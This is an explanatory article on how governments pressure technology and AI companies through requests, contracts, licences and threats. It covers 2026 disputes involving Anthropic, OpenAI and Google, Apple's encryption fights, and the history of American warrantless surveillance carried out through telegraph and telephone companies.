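# Informal government leverage over technology companies

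## What informal government leverage is

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), US officials said they spent hours on June 12, 2026, asking Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, to withdraw its newest system. Anthropic did not agree, and by evening the officials had sent it an export-control order.

Informal government leverage is a government's ability to change what a company does without a law, rule or court order that requires the change. Governments have used it on telephone companies, internet platforms, chipmakers and, lately, AI developers. Most of the public record is American, because American lawsuits, leaks and inquiries have brought more of it into the open, but other governments use it too. *Trust the Process*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes pressure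 on technology companies as an everyday habit of both American parties and of governments around the world.

Jawboning is the American term for the spoken form of informal leverage, in which officials use requests, criticism or threats to press a private company to do something they have not legally ordered. The legal scholar Derek Bambauer's *Against Jawboning* uses the word more narrowly, for informal enforcement at the edge of officials' authority or outside it. Informal leverage is broader than jawboning under either definition, because a large contract or a delayed licence can influence a company even if nobody makes a demand.

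### From request to rule

Officials who want something from a company can choose among steps of rising compulsion:

1. A request carries no stated penalty. In the 1970s the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, wanted the television networks to adopt a "Family Hour" suitable for children. He later testified that he had only been offering "some thoughts". The broadcasters swiftly complied, as Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, recounts.
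2. An incentive makes compliance pay. An agency choosing between bidders can give a better rating to a company that has joined a programme nobody has to join.
3. A threat names the consequence of refusing. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 on a Friday afternoon to accept "all lawful use" of its models. Otherwise, according to Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, the Pentagon might invoke a Korean War law for compelling production, or label the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government work.
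4. A company-specific order binds one firm. The June order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that a company now needs an export licence for a stated item. A 2018 statute allows such letters, and Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, Just Security explains.
5. A general rule binds every company of a given kind.

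*Regulation by Enforcement*, a law review article, describes agencies' formal and informal tools as lying along "a continuum of intensity". Officials can start anywhere on this continuum and skip steps.

Requests, incentives and threats are informal leverage, while general rules are not. Company-specific orders are harder to classify. A company that ignores an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department breaks export law, so the letter is a formal act. The law firm HSF Kramer nevertheless calls it "an informal tool" in *License to model* (2026), which is understandable because Commerce sends the letter privately to one company, with no public proceeding beforehand. The sensible way to classify these letters is by who responds to them. Anthropic obeyed an order, but a competitor that changes its plans after reading about the letter is responding to informal leverage, because it has received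 no order.

### The formal power behind the request

Most requests work because the company knows what the official could do next. Álvarez Ugarte, a researcher in Buenos Aires, therefore defines a threat of regulation broadly, as any word or act by which officials with regulatory power signal that they want different conduct, whether or not they mention a penalty. He says officials speak under a "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase from political science. In 2025 the network ABC took Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show off the air after the FCC chairman publicly pressed it to, though he had issued no order. Television stations need FCC licences, and communications law makes "the public interest" the test for much of what the FCC decides. R Street Institute's *Four Simple Reforms to Address Government Jawboning and Protect Speech* criticizes this phrase for having no strict definition. Because the standard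 is so loose, a broadcaster has reason to take even a casual remark from the regulator seriously.

Observatorio Legislativo CELE's *Jawboning and lawboning*, an essay comparing America and Europe, describes several ways officials can compel what they lack the authority to order. Sometimes they bluff, as when a Rhode Island commission threatened booksellers with obscenity prosecutions that it had no power to bring. A bluff works only if the target believes the power exists. Sometimes officials hold a real power and threaten to use it for an unrelated purpose, which the essay likens to blackmail. Mississippi's attorney general, for example, threatened Google with prosecution over matters such as drug trafficking, as part of a scheme to make it take down copyrighted material. And sometimes a company depends so much on the state's goodwill that nobody needs to threaten anything, which the essay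 calls domination.

### Regulation, court orders and nationalization

Regulation differs from informal leverage in that it is general and published, and companies can challenge it in court. The European Union's AI Act is a clear example because it applies to every company that sells the systems it covers, anyone can read it, and courts can hear disputes about it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* contrasts the Act and Britain's Online Safety Act with the American pattern of company-by-company interventions with few published standards. Officials can still apply informal pressure when a statute exists, though. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, a European commissioner wrote public letters pressing platforms over their content, and the law's duties are vague enough that nobody could say with confidence whether he had exceeded his authority.

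A court order comes from a judge, names the party it binds and can be appealed. In 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court justice ordered the social network X blocked across the country after the company defied him. This was not informal leverage, although Álvarez Ugarte traces the clash to requests that X had not fulfilled.

Informal leverage lets the state influence what a company does while the shareholders keep ownership. Nationalization changes who owns the company, as in 1912, when the British Post Office took over the National Telephone Company and the state then ran nearly all of the country's telephones. Some writers nevertheless speak of "soft nationalization" when the state accumulates many informal levers. The Family Hour is a simple case of informal leverage, in which a regulator made no rule but wanted something from an industry that needed licences.

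A contract term that every supplier must accept is harder to classify. In 2026 the US Energy Department began adding a clause to its contracts on "unbiased AI principles", which follow from a presidential order against "woke AI". Compliance is a condition of winning the contract and of being paid, and the clause passes down to subcontractors at every tier (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). The clause should be classified by what happens to a company that refuses it. That company loses a customer but breaks no law, so the clause is leverage exercised through procurement (government buying and the terms that go with it), even though it resembles regulation in being written down and the same for everyone.

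That answer can change with time. FedRAMP, the American security programme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies, became in practice a requirement for selling cloud services to them, and was later written into statute. The distinction also stops mattering much to a company if most of its large customers hold federal contracts and pass the clause along, because it can't then avoid the requirement by refusing to sell to the government.

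The other hard case is a scheme that officials call voluntary while they hold a licensing power in reserve. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other outside partners. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. It more or less had to, because a mandatory scheme would have needed a basis in statute, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains. Ten days later Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news".

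*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The White House maintains that it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Both statements can be true, and together they describe informal leverage fairly well. OpenAI had received no order and would have broken no rule by refusing, but it changed its launch anyway. It is less certain how far the Anthropic letter caused the change. OpenAI was already inclined to cooperate, having said within days of the June 2 signing that it would take part in the scheme. But it had been planning an open launch, and gave that up only when officials asked.

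### The four channels

Pressure reaches companies through buying, permission, people and requests, and one agency will often use several of these together.

Buying covers awarding contracts, setting their terms and excluding suppliers. The Pentagon is the most important user of this leverage because it is the largest buyer in the American government. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, points out that the government is the biggest customer, writes the purchasing rules and controls access to federal business. No private customer has all three roles. She also shows how joining a programme first earns a bidder extra credit and later becomes a requirement for bidding.

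Permission covers licences, merger approvals and anything else a company cannot lawfully do without official consent. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology, and the FCC controls broadcasting licences and reviews communications mergers. The June 2 order gave a related role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Its director uses a classified benchmark to decide which AI models are powerful enough for the special review. The NSA does not grant licences, and its designation is closer to a warning label, but Tillipman expects government buyers to attach consequences to it.

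Governments also influence companies through people, though less visibly. They hire from companies, send officials to work in them, sometimes take seats on their boards, and decide who may hold a security clearance, the official permission to handle secrets. Clearances give the Pentagon particular influence, because a contractor cannot do classified work without cleared staff. Companies can influence the government through people too. In May 2026, the White House called off Trump's signing of the AI order while company executives were already flying to Washington for it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning with industry's objections. The version Trump signed in June cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

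Every agency can make informal requests because they require no budget or statute. The White House has the most to gain from them, since a company that hears from the president's staff knows that the other agencies also answer to the president. The NSA has long relied on such requests to get help from communications companies, mostly in secret. The Commerce Department uses them too, and one of its offices tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the leading developers.

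### The case for and against informal methods

Officials like these tools partly because they are fast. According to S&P Global, a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not need to. Officials also like the secrecy. Álvarez Ugarte sorted 92 events from 2021 that a federal court had listed in a lawsuit over the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies. Of these, 67 were emails, meetings or calls, and 23 were public statements or announcements. One court picked these events, and critics dispute its reading of the record, so the exact proportion should not carry much weight. But without the lawsuit, nobody outside would have known about most of the emails, meetings and calls.

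Informal methods also let officials avoid a legislative vote. Two American copyright bills, known as SOPA and PIPA, failed in Congress, but large internet companies later adopted some of their provisions voluntarily. The Cato Institute's *Jawboning against Speech* makes the strong claim that informal pressure on the right middlemen can achieve nearly anything that legislation can, and many things that it cannot. Officials are most tempted to use such pressure in the United States, where Congress often deadlocks, the Constitution forbids much regulation of speech, and officials can easily reach the companies.

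Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argues that threats by regulators suit a rapidly changing industry, where the facts are unclear and still shifting, but are much harder to justify in a settled one. Studies of American environmental and securities regulation, which Álvarez Ugarte collects, find that companies are more likely to adopt voluntary measures when officials press them. Replying to Wu, Jerry Brito (2014) argues that agencies often choose informal tools to avoid the review that would otherwise slow them down.

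Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is close to an ideal case for Wu's argument. But uncertainty also makes informal decisions worse. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a method of getting around the model's safeguards was serious, and they had no agreed scale for judging it. A source familiar with the episode told Axios that a shared standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. Informal pressure can give officials time to work out such a standard, but it does little to produce one if the dealings stay secret and other companies cannot learn from them.

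Companies under informal pressure lose notice of what they must fix. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which left the company guessing at how to address it. Companies also lose equal treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief opposing the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, accuses the government of repeatedly singling out one AI company. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the same level of danger. Without a published threshold, neither competitors nor the public can check whether this is true.

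The largest loss when the government uses informal leverage is court review. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* observes that a statute restricting speech is visible and its opponents can promptly challenge it in court, whereas jawboning happens in private emails and phone calls. A company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal. A company that objects to the NSA's label can contest the visible terms of a contract that relies on it, but probably not the classified benchmark behind the label. Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but in June it asked for a process set out in statute, with rules that a company could read beforehand.

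## Why companies comply and what lets them refuse

In June 2026 Anthropic declined a government request to withdraw a model, while OpenAI agreed to limit a launch. The simplest way to explain such differences is to compare what a company would lose by agreeing with what it would lose by refusing.

### A simple bargaining model

A company complies with a demand when

R + pL > C + qD

The left side is what the company gains by agreeing, including the punishment it escapes. The right side is what agreeing costs it.

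- R is the reward for complying, such as a contract or a faster licence.
- p is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the government punishes a refusal.
- L is the company's loss if the government does punish it.
- C is the direct cost of complying, such as engineers' time or lost sales.
- q is the chance that outsiders learn of the cooperation.
- D is the damage if they learn of it, through lawsuits, lost customers or resignations.

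The products pL and qD are expected losses, so a 20 percent chance of losing $200 million counts as $40 million.

Suppose an agency asks a cloud company for customer records. The figures here are invented. Complying would bring a contract worth $10 million, but the work would cost $5 million and carry a one-in-ten chance of an exposure costing $300 million. Refusing would carry a one-in-five chance of losing a licence worth $200 million.

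| Situation | Value of complying (R + pL) | Cost of complying (C + qD) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50 | 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 35 | Comply |
| A leak raises q to 0.6 | 50 | 5 + 0.6 × 300 = 185 | Refuse |
| After the leak, immunity cuts D to 60 | 50 | 5 + 0.6 × 60 = 41 | Comply |

The company refuses once the chance of exposure passes 15 percent. After the leak, the agency could regain its cooperation by raising either the chance of punishment from 20 percent to more than 87.5 percent or the reward from 10 to more than 145. Immunity has the same effect and requires much less of the agency, which helps explain why companies ask for legal cover, meaning a letter, certificate, directive or statute that protects them from liability. The telephone company Qwest refused an NSA request for customer records because it doubted that the request was legal without court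 approval. Immunity removes only the legal part of D, though, and customers can still leave.

Governments can change most of these quantities. Contracts raise R, and the power to exclude a supplier raises L. A licensing agency can impose a large L with little effort, just by delaying a license. Secrecy rules lower q.

### Threats in place of rules

Economists have modelled a version of this bargain without the secrecy. In Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a polluter can accept a voluntary agreement or wait to see whether the legislature imposes a rule. It agrees when the agreement costs less than the rule would, multiplied by the chance that the rule will pass (pL > C in the symbols above). Both sides can benefit, because a voluntary deal lets the company choose the cheapest method and saves the regulator administrative costs, as Segerson and Miceli had argued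 in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997).

A weak threat therefore produces a weak agreement. If p is 0.2 and L is 200, the polluter will accept terms that cost it at most 40. In the 1998 article, whether such agreements help the environment depends on how serious the threat is and which side has the bargaining power.

Two features of the pollution case do not carry over well to technology companies. The polluter is threatened only with the rule itself, so it cannot lose more than the legislature would have imposed anyway. When an agency threatens an unrelated contract or licence, the loss L can be many times larger than anything a legislature would have voted for. The model also deals with one polluter at a time. If a legislature threatens a whole industry, each company is tempted to leave the voluntary work that would prevent the law to the others. Officials avoid this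 free riding when they press one company by name, which is probably one reason they like to do it.

In a fast-changing industry, a rule written early may make a wrong guess into law, while officials can revise or drop a threat. Wu therefore considers threats useful in such industries and "not simply a procedural end run" around rulemaking. Brito objects that Wu is defending policymaking through "completely unenforceable threats".

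The bargaining model shows why that objection matters. A company that puts p at 0.2 will obey even an agency that is bluffing, because it could discover its mistake only by refusing, which would mean risking 200. Wu's argument is strongest where the agency could lawfully make the rule it is hinting at, because the threat then gives companies notice of a rule they could actually face. The argument is a weaker guide to when threats should stop, because no official has the job of declaring that an industry has settled down, and an agency that gets results from threats has little reason to announce it.

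### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that executives care only about money, but some cooperate because they think helping their country is right, particularly after an attack. Patriotism could be included in R, but it differs from a contract because officials do not pay for it and it may lead a company to help even when the other figures favor refusal.

A company that refuses the government's terms may also lose business to a competitor that accepts them. Exposure does less damage as more companies sign, because customers have fewer places to go and journalists have less reason to single out any one company.

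The symbol q covers exposure to outsiders, but a company's engineers often know what it has agreed to long before the public does. They can protest or leave while the arrangement is still secret.

Officials have to guess all of the company's figures from outside, and they can guess badly. Despite the Pentagon's threats, Anthropic refused "all lawful use" terms and accepted the loss of military business. Besides complying or refusing, a company can delay, offer less than officials asked for, or stop selling the product in question.

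### How large companies resist

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold people's communications and on whose cooperation government surveillance depends, can also constrain the state. They litigate and insist on strict procedure, design products that make surveillance harder, and campaign for public and political support. Lawfare noted that Rozenshtein was working at the Justice Department by the time he posted the article.

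Litigation lowers p because a court may forbid the punishment, and it gives the company more time. Product design raises C because a company that cannot read its customers' data would have to rebuild its product to help. Campaigning raises D because a company that has publicly promised to protect its customers will lose more by breaking that promise. These methods are easier for a large company that has its own lawyers, controls its own hardware and has hundreds of millions of customers. A small supplier that depends on one government buyer can barely use them.

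Resistance is also unusual. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* survey that takes up Rozenshtein's argument, reports that Google received 16,823 law enforcement requests in six months and Twitter 2,111. Each company produced at least some information for about 80 percent of them. These figures are weak evidence about informal leverage, because police usually make such requests under legal authority, but they show that the famous fights were exceptions to routine cooperation. Companies that go to court can also lose, as Yahoo did when it challenged a surveillance directive before the secret court that hears American intelligence cases.

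### Apple and the FBI

On December 2, 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used but could not get past the passcode. In February 2016, a court ordered Apple to help, which would have required it to write software that disabled the phone's protections against repeated guessing. Apple refused, challenged the order in court and published an open letter to its customers.

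A court order is not informal leverage, but the case is a good test of Rozenshtein's argument because Apple used all three of his methods. The first was design, since Apple had built its recent phones so that it could not unlock them itself. The company had also made public promises. MacAnorak's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026) recounts that in January 2014 its chief executive, Tim Cook, told ABC News that the government had no access to Apple's servers and that "they would have to cart us out in a box for that". He was talking about servers, not phones, but customers would have seen little difference. Apple therefore stood to lose more by giving in than a company that had promised nothing.

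In March 2016 the Justice Department told the court that it had got into the phone with outside help, and dropped the case. No court ever ruled on Apple's challenge, so it is unclear whether Apple would have won. But Apple was able to hold out against a court order in a terrorism case for several weeks, long enough for the government to find another way in. A company with a less secure product would not have had that choice, because it could have opened the phone itself.

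### Apple and the British notice

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice. According to Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is suing over the matter, these are secret orders that compel a company to change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. The Home Office gave one to Apple in January 2025. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data, including backups and photos, on the customer's own devices, so that Apple cannot read the data. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that a court filing later indicated that the notice covered customers anywhere in the world.

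The notice was a legal order, but much of the bargaining around it was informal. The Act barred Apple from saying that it had received a notice, so it could not campaign publicly as it had in 2016. On February 7, 2025, the *Washington Post* reported the notice. Later that month Apple, without giving a reason, stopped new British customers from turning the feature on. It also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

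Apple partly complied by withdrawing the feature. British customers without Advanced Data Protection have iCloud's standard protection, under which Apple holds the keys and can answer a lawful request. MacAnorak argues that this satisfied the law without a backdoor, and Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, also judges that Apple effectively complied. That seems right for customers in Britain, but the withdrawal could not fully satisfy a worldwide notice because it did not help the Home Office get data from customers elsewhere.

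Apple's most effective help came from the US government. President Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review of it. In July 2025 a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office would "basically" have to back down, and in August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in September the Home Office issued a second notice, reportedly limited to British customers, and officials told the same newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing them. Gabbard had said she was concerned about Americans' data, and the narrower notice addressed that concern. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, points out that Britain narrowed the demand only after losing the first dispute.

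The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026. The judges first had to decide whether the government could keep refusing to confirm that the notice existed. On November 19, in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled that it could not.

The government's evidence on this point was poor. Its witness maintained that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, and that an investigation into the press reports had found no government source. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Secretary also produced no assessment of whether the disclosures of April 2025, when the tribunal first named Apple publicly, had done any harm. The judges inferred that the government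 had authorized the briefings behind the newspaper stories. If they were right, officials were using secrecy to control who heard about the notice as well as to keep it from enemies. Two members of Congress also told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

The judges accepted that publishing the notice's contents would damage national security, but they have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. Both sides are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate a company's security features, and whether the interference with privacy goes further than its purpose requires, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). As of November 21, new British customers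 still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had set no deadline. In *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, Tsai (2026) wonders whether Apple will ever enforce the requirement.

A government spokesperson said after the ruling that such decisions belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is the best general argument against corporate refusal. It is weaker here because the same government spent almost two years trying to stop voters from learning that it had made the decision. So far Apple still offers the feature outside Britain, but the Home Office has prevented new customers in Britain from getting it.

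### Google and Project Maven

Unlike at Apple, the resistance at Google came from employees. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to stop working on it, and that dozens resigned the following month. At the start of June Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

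The protest ended one contract but not Google's wider work with the military. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the same announcement that the company would continue working with the military "in many other areas", AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported. Still, staff opinion had changed the company's decision, which the bargaining model could explain only by counting resignations as a harm of complying. Google also faced no known punishment for leaving Maven, so refusing did it little harm.

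Google has since moved back towards the Pentagon. It won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles. It later supplied its Gemini AI models to three million Pentagon personnel. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Around 600 Google employees, more than 20 of them directors or vice presidents, had signed a letter against the classified deal. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google cannot monitor what happens on networks cut off from the internet, so trust would be the only safeguard. The letter later had about 1,000 signatures. Google went ahead with the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

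Under Google's contract with the Pentagon, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful government actions. He found Google's terms more permissive than the public part of OpenAI's contract.

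Several things had changed since 2018, and it is hard to separate their effects. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Many staff did not know about the 2026 deal because the company had never clearly announced it. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused them and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. In the model's terms, Google could only guess at p and L in 2018, but by 2026 it could see what had happened to a competitor that refused.

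The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier. The growth of Google's military business probably mattered more, and what happened to Anthropic removed any remaining case for refusing. Customers may now have more influence than staff. OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to a boycott of ChatGPT as well as employee protests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic," and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

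At Google, the protest has turned into individual departures. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had lobbied senior colleagues against the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he writes that managers insisted Google would not give in, and that the company then quietly signed the contract. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director also left over the company's military contracts. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. Google loses some skilled people through these resignations, but they also shrink the group most likely to organize against the next contract.

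One DeepMind researcher who stayed told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone. He worried that "all lawful purposes" contracts set a precedent, and that companies would find it much harder to tighten the terms once more capable systems arrive.

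## Telephone and telegraph companies and surveillance without warrants

American communications companies have twice given intelligence agencies their customers' messages on a large scale without warrants. Telegraph companies did so from 1945 to 1975, and telephone and internet carriers did so after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials got access by asking, and the executives worried mainly about being sued or prosecuted.

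### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American censorship laws gave military censors every international telegram. The Army wanted to keep receiving foreign governments' messages after the war, so in August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for them. The fullest account of what followed is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976.

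The first official the Army men met, at ITT, "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. The Army men then went back to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one holding out. ITT's president agreed that same day, and RCA's president was also willing, but both wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

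The companies' own lawyers had all advised against it, because the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who transmitted a message to reveal its contents. The Army's representatives reported that the executives feared the favourable opinions they had seen, which came from military lawyers, would not stand up in a civil court. The representatives said the executives also feared that the communications workers' union, which had reported smaller infractions before, would find out and make trouble. In the bargaining model, these are worries about D, the damage from exposure, and q, the chance of it. The executives were prepared to overrule their lawyers if the attorney general would protect them. The committee found no record that he promised to, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

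In 1947 the companies wanted firmer promises. On December 16, Defense Secretary James Forrestal, speaking for President Truman, told executives of ITT and RCA that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not face prosecution, but that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to get Congress to amend the 1934 Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but some members objected, and the administration dropped it to avoid a public debate in the Senate. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, repeated the assurances in 1949. The Church Committee found no sign that the companies asked again, so for the next 26 years they relied on spoken assurances, even though these expired when Truman left office.

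RCA and ITT gave the government nearly all their international traffic. Western Union gave it only certain foreign messages and, from 1959, everything sent to one country. At first Army staff in civilian clothes sorted RCA's paper tapes by hand on the company's premises. RCA moved to magnetic tape in 1963, and by the following year the NSA, which had inherited the project, could search the messages by computer. This let it pick out telegrams to and from Americans on its "watch lists". Other agencies supplied the names, which came to include antiwar and civil rights activists. Couriers took the tapes to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland and back on the same day until 1966, when the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape business, where the NSA could copy them. The NSA never obtained a warrant for any of the telegrams. In the last two or three years of the project,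 its analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month.

Executives had understood from the start that the government would use only foreign targets' messages, according to the Church Committee's public session of November 6, 1975. They did not want to keep any documents. No one at the companies later asked whether the NSA was reading Americans' telegrams, and the NSA did not tell them. The managers who handled the deliveries assumed that someone senior had approved the arrangement long ago. In 1968 a Western Union vice president found an NSA microfilm machine in his own transmission room. When his colleagues questioned the NSA's courier, the courier said he came from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. Western Union kept supplying messages until 1972.

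Both sides told the committee that the companies had acted out of patriotism and received no money or favours. Patriotism was probably a motive, but ITT's change of mind suggests that the Army's remark about standing alone also mattered.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the project on May 15, 1975. The NSA said the project no longer produced valuable intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown. Frank Church, the committee's chairman, made the findings public that November over the NSA's objections. The House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights, chaired by Bella Abzug, held its own hearings. In February 1976 it voted 6 to 1 to recommend contempt citations for an NSA employee, three FBI agents and a former agent who had refused to testify, according to its announcement, *Abzug Panel Recommends Contempt Citations for FBI and NSA Employees* (1976). Prosecutors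 never charged the companies, so Forrestal's promise held. In 1978 Congress passed FISA, which created a secret court to approve intelligence wiretaps.

### The President's Surveillance Program

Soon after September 11, 2001, the White House asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether his agency could do more against terrorism. He said it could not within its existing authority, then described what it could do with more authority. President George W. Bush signed the first authorization in October and renewed it about every 45 days until early 2007. It let the NSA intercept messages into and out of the United States without a FISA court order when one party appeared to be linked to al-Qaeda. It also covered activities that the government kept secret for longer, including the bulk collection of Americans' call and email records. The basic official account is the *Unclassified Report on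 the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies. The Justice Department's inspector general acknowledged that the fuller classified version was released in part only after the *New York Times* sued for it.

This time the government gave the carriers written assurances, in letters sent at regular intervals beginning soon after the September 11 attacks. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had read all of the letters, reported in 2007 that each one said the president had authorized the activity, and all but one also said the attorney general had found it lawful. No law required the attorney general to certify the programme, but Alberto Gonzales, White House counsel when it began, told the inspectors general that it was important for the cooperating companies to know that the attorney general had done so.

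The signature gave less assurance that the programme was legal than it appeared to. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the programme on the day he first learned of it. For more than a year and a half, the legal analysis behind it came from one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, whose own supervisor did not know about the programme. Yoo wrote his first opinion directly defending it in November 2001, after it had begun. The carriers had no way to learn any of this.

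After Yoo left in 2003, two other Justice Department lawyers, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, reviewed his work. They concluded that he had not accurately described some of the secret activities and that those activities therefore lacked legal support. The authorization was due to expire on March 11, 2004. Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. By Comey's account, Vice President Dick Cheney warned him on March 9 that refusing to approve the renewal would risk "thousands" of lives. Comey would not approve it without changes. The next evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the document to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft repeated the legal objections, said that he was not the attorney general at that moment, and pointed to Comey.

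President Bush signed the renewal the next morning, with Gonzales certifying it instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. On March 17 Bush gave way and changed or stopped the activities the Justice Department had objected to.

The Senate committee noted that one letter to the carriers, covering less than sixty days, stated that the counsel to the president had found the activity lawful. The description fits the March 11 renewal, which ran until May 6. A careful lawyer at a telephone company could have seen that the president's counsel, not the attorney general, was now vouching for the programme, but could not have found out why.

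### Mark Klein and the lawsuit against AT&T

The *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. The next month Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took company documents to the digital-rights group EFF. Klein had worked at an AT&T building on Folsom Street in San Francisco, where fibre-optic cables carried internet traffic between AT&T and other networks. He described a splitter that divided the light in the cables, sending one copy of the traffic on to its destination and another to a locked room, 641A. Normally only a technician with NSA clearance could enter the room. The documents listed the equipment inside, including a machine that could examine large volumes of traffic as it passed.

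Klein had strong evidence of what AT&T had built. A splitter copies everything in the cable, so the copies must have included messages between Americans. Klein could not see which messages the machines selected or stored, so his evidence of what the NSA did with the copies was much weaker.

In *Hepting v. AT&T*, which EFF filed in January 2006, customers accused the company of breaking surveillance law by helping the NSA. The government intervened and asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss the case because a trial would expose state secrets. Walker refused that July, reasoning that the government and AT&T had already disclosed so much that the existence of some cooperation between them was hardly a secret. He also held that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed the alleged dragnet was lawful. Other customers filed dozens of similar suits around the country. Because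 surveillance statutes set minimum damages for each victim, carriers with millions of customers faced potential losses in the billions, the kind of legal danger that telegraph executives had feared in 1945.

### The 2008 immunity and Section 702

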